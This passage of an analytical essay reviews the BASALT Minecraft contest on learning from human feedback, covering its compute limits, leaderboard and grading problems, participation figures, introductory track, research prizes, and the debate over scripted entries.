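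The limit on computing time also held back methods that learn from comparisons, because they usually need the agent to practise a great deal. Goecks and colleagues ruled out reinforcement learning in 2021 partly for this reason. The 2022 machine had 12 processor cores. If each core ran one copy of the game at normal speed, and a team spent one of the four days allowed on each task, its agent could get twelve days of practice per task. OpenAI had used 22 years of play to train VPT with a reward. Mining diamonds, the goal of that training, is a longer task than making a waterfall, but the gap is so large that lack of practice may explain the low scores of KAIROS and KABasalt better than any fault in human feedback.

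In 2021, NotYourRL came closest to using live feedback, but the team ran out of time and replaced people's choices with automatic ones. In their retrospective on that year, Shah and colleagues say that real human feedback would most likely have made the team's reward model more useful. KAIROS's 2022 entry is the closest test of this claim. Its score doesn't support the claim, but the entry also used a different algorithm, different controls and a different starting network, so it is weak evidence either way.

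The organisers might have run short of time if several finalists had needed contractors to give live feedback. Shah and colleagues say that the absence of live feedback made retraining much simpler, yet they still announced the 2021 winners only about a week before the workshop.

### Choosing between versions without a score

Entrants had no reward function for measuring whether a change had helped, so the organisers planned a public leaderboard based on votes. Anyone could vote by comparing two videos. Under the proposal, entrants also had to compare other teams' agents for every submission after their first, which would take one or two hours for a set of four agents. Five lottery prizes were meant to attract more voters.

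The plan would probably have been too small even if everyone had followed it. At five minutes per comparison, the pace of the 2022 judges, two hours allows 24 comparisons, or six per task. Each comparison involves two agents, so the average agent would be in about twelve per task. With TrueSkill's standard settings and no draws, twelve comparisons between evenly matched new agents leave each rating with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. This matches the uncertainty on AIcrowd's list of house submissions and is large enough to explain why the public order of the teams was completely different from the final one.

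Teams could also watch their own agents, but this takes time and can miss fairly large improvements. If a change raises an agent's success rate at the waterfall from 20 to 40 per cent, a developer who watches ten attempts by each version may have to watch 100 minutes of video. There is a 22 per cent chance that the better version will succeed no more often than the old one in those attempts.

In 2022 the organisers replaced the votes with grades, so judging no longer depended on volunteers. They watched one recording of the agent on each task and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant as good as a random agent, 2 as good as the baseline and 5 as good as a person. One recording was too few to judge an agent reliably. GoUp made a waterfall in only about a third of its attempts, so a single video would usually have shown a failure. Most teams also finished close to the baseline and would have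 deserved much the same grade. AIcrowd promised only a rough ordering, and the organisers do not appear to have published how well it matched the final one.

### Participation and the introductory track

In 2021, BASALT had about two-thirds as many registered participants as Diamond (300 compared with 450) but less than a quarter as many submissions. Besides the missing reward, the poor leaderboard and the awkward submission system, Shah and colleagues suspected other causes. Some people found the contest's web page confusing, and even the cave task was too hard for quick progress. All of these problems would put people off after they had registered.

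A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that Diamond, as Kanervisto and colleagues describe, had an introductory track that year, open to any technique, while BASALT had nothing easier than its four tasks.

BASALT got an introductory track of its own in 2022, with the diamond-shovel task, and the figures rose:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 358 | 446 |
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
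| Submissions | 271 | 504 |
| Submissions per team | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Teams on the final leaderboard | 10 | 11 |

In their 2022 retrospective, Milani and colleagues partly credit the new track for the extra submissions and think the growth came mostly from less experienced teams. The last row of the table supports this. The track seems to have made entering easier, but there is little sign that it led many people on to the fuzzy tasks. The organisers could check this by counting the teams that entered both tracks.

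The shovel task was easy for anyone who started from VPT. An agent's score was its best result in 20 attempts, and one of OpenAI's VPT models already obtained a diamond in about 20 per cent of attempts. At that rate, it has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of getting at least one diamond in 20. Milani and colleagues say they meant the track to introduce people to the software and the submission system. It could do this well, but teams couldn't use it to check whether their agents were getting better at making waterfalls.

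### Research prizes and baselines

Milani and colleagues openly discuss the mismatch between the contest's aim and its ranking. They write that entrants in reinforcement or imitation learning contests can usually place high without following the organisers' intent. Diamond's organisers dealt with this through strict rules, which took extra work. BASALT's organisers allowed any method and paid separately for interesting research.

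In 2022 the organisers set aside $5,000 for prizes chosen by five advisers. AIcrowd's announcement said the money might go to new negative results, results that were unusually good for their approach, behaviour that went beyond solving the task, such as human-like play, or new knowledge about learning from feedback. Each adviser read descriptions of the methods, watched the agents and chose one team for a $1,000 prize. The advisers could look at the scores, but tended to prefer elegant and ambitious ideas even if the agent had done badly. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS.

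The prizes went to two teams that would have won nothing based on ranking alone, but it is less clear whether the prizes influenced what any team built. First place paid $7,000, so a team that cared mainly about money still had good reason to write scripts. KAIROS already had a winning scripted agent from 2021 but chose to develop a new learning algorithm, probably because its members found that research interesting.

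The prizes also did not make low scores useful as negative results. It is unclear from KAIROS's score whether people's comparisons were unhelpful, whether there were too few of them, or whether reinforcement learning had damaged what VPT had already learned. To find out, the team would have to train the same agent with and without the comparisons and have people judge both.

More baselines might have done more to change what entrants tried. Shah and colleagues recommended them after the first contest, to make entry easier and to increase the variety of methods among teams that start from the organisers' code. All but about five teams did so in 2021. The main baseline in 2022 was again behavioural cloning, though now built on VPT, and Milani and colleagues repeated the recommendation afterwards. With a working baseline that included a reward model, KABasalt would have avoided its software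 problems and spent the time on its own idea.

### Whether a scripted win counts as progress

Shah and colleagues think hand-written parts are acceptable, because designers of real systems may use anything that works. One commenter on *BASALT* also defended them, arguing that learning a task entirely from demonstrations or a description was too big a jump for current research and that the field needed easier steps on the way.

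Banning scripts would not have produced winners that used live feedback either. If KAIROS and GoUp had been excluded, obsidian would have won in 2021 by imitating recordings, and UniTeam would have won in 2022 by searching through them. Entrants preferred recorded data to live feedback whether or not they wrote scripts, so the organisers would have needed separate remedies for the use of scripts and the limited use of live feedback.

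But researchers learn little about general methods from scripts written for known tasks. GoUp's house-building routine can't build a bridge, and improving a waterfall script doesn't help the organisers develop an assistant that questions instructions when it should.

Shah expected this to matter less once researchers used the tasks outside the contest. If someone wrote up a solution made of special-case heuristics, he said, "that would be an embarrassing paper". Goecks and colleagues did publish a paper about their partly scripted agent, at a symposium on combining machine learning with hand-coded knowledge, and presented that combination as the agent's main strength.

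The organisers could have tested for generality directly, because they already reran the finalists' training code. They could have run that code on recordings of a fifth task that the teams had never seen, and asked judges to rate the resulting agents. Obsidian's method could have attempted this because it barely changed from task to task, while the scripts of KAIROS and GoUp would have had no steps for the new task. Shah objected to secret tasks on the grounds that designers of real systems know their tasks in advance. That is true of a company that builds a machine for a single job, but a company that sells a general assistant doesn't know what its customers will ask for.
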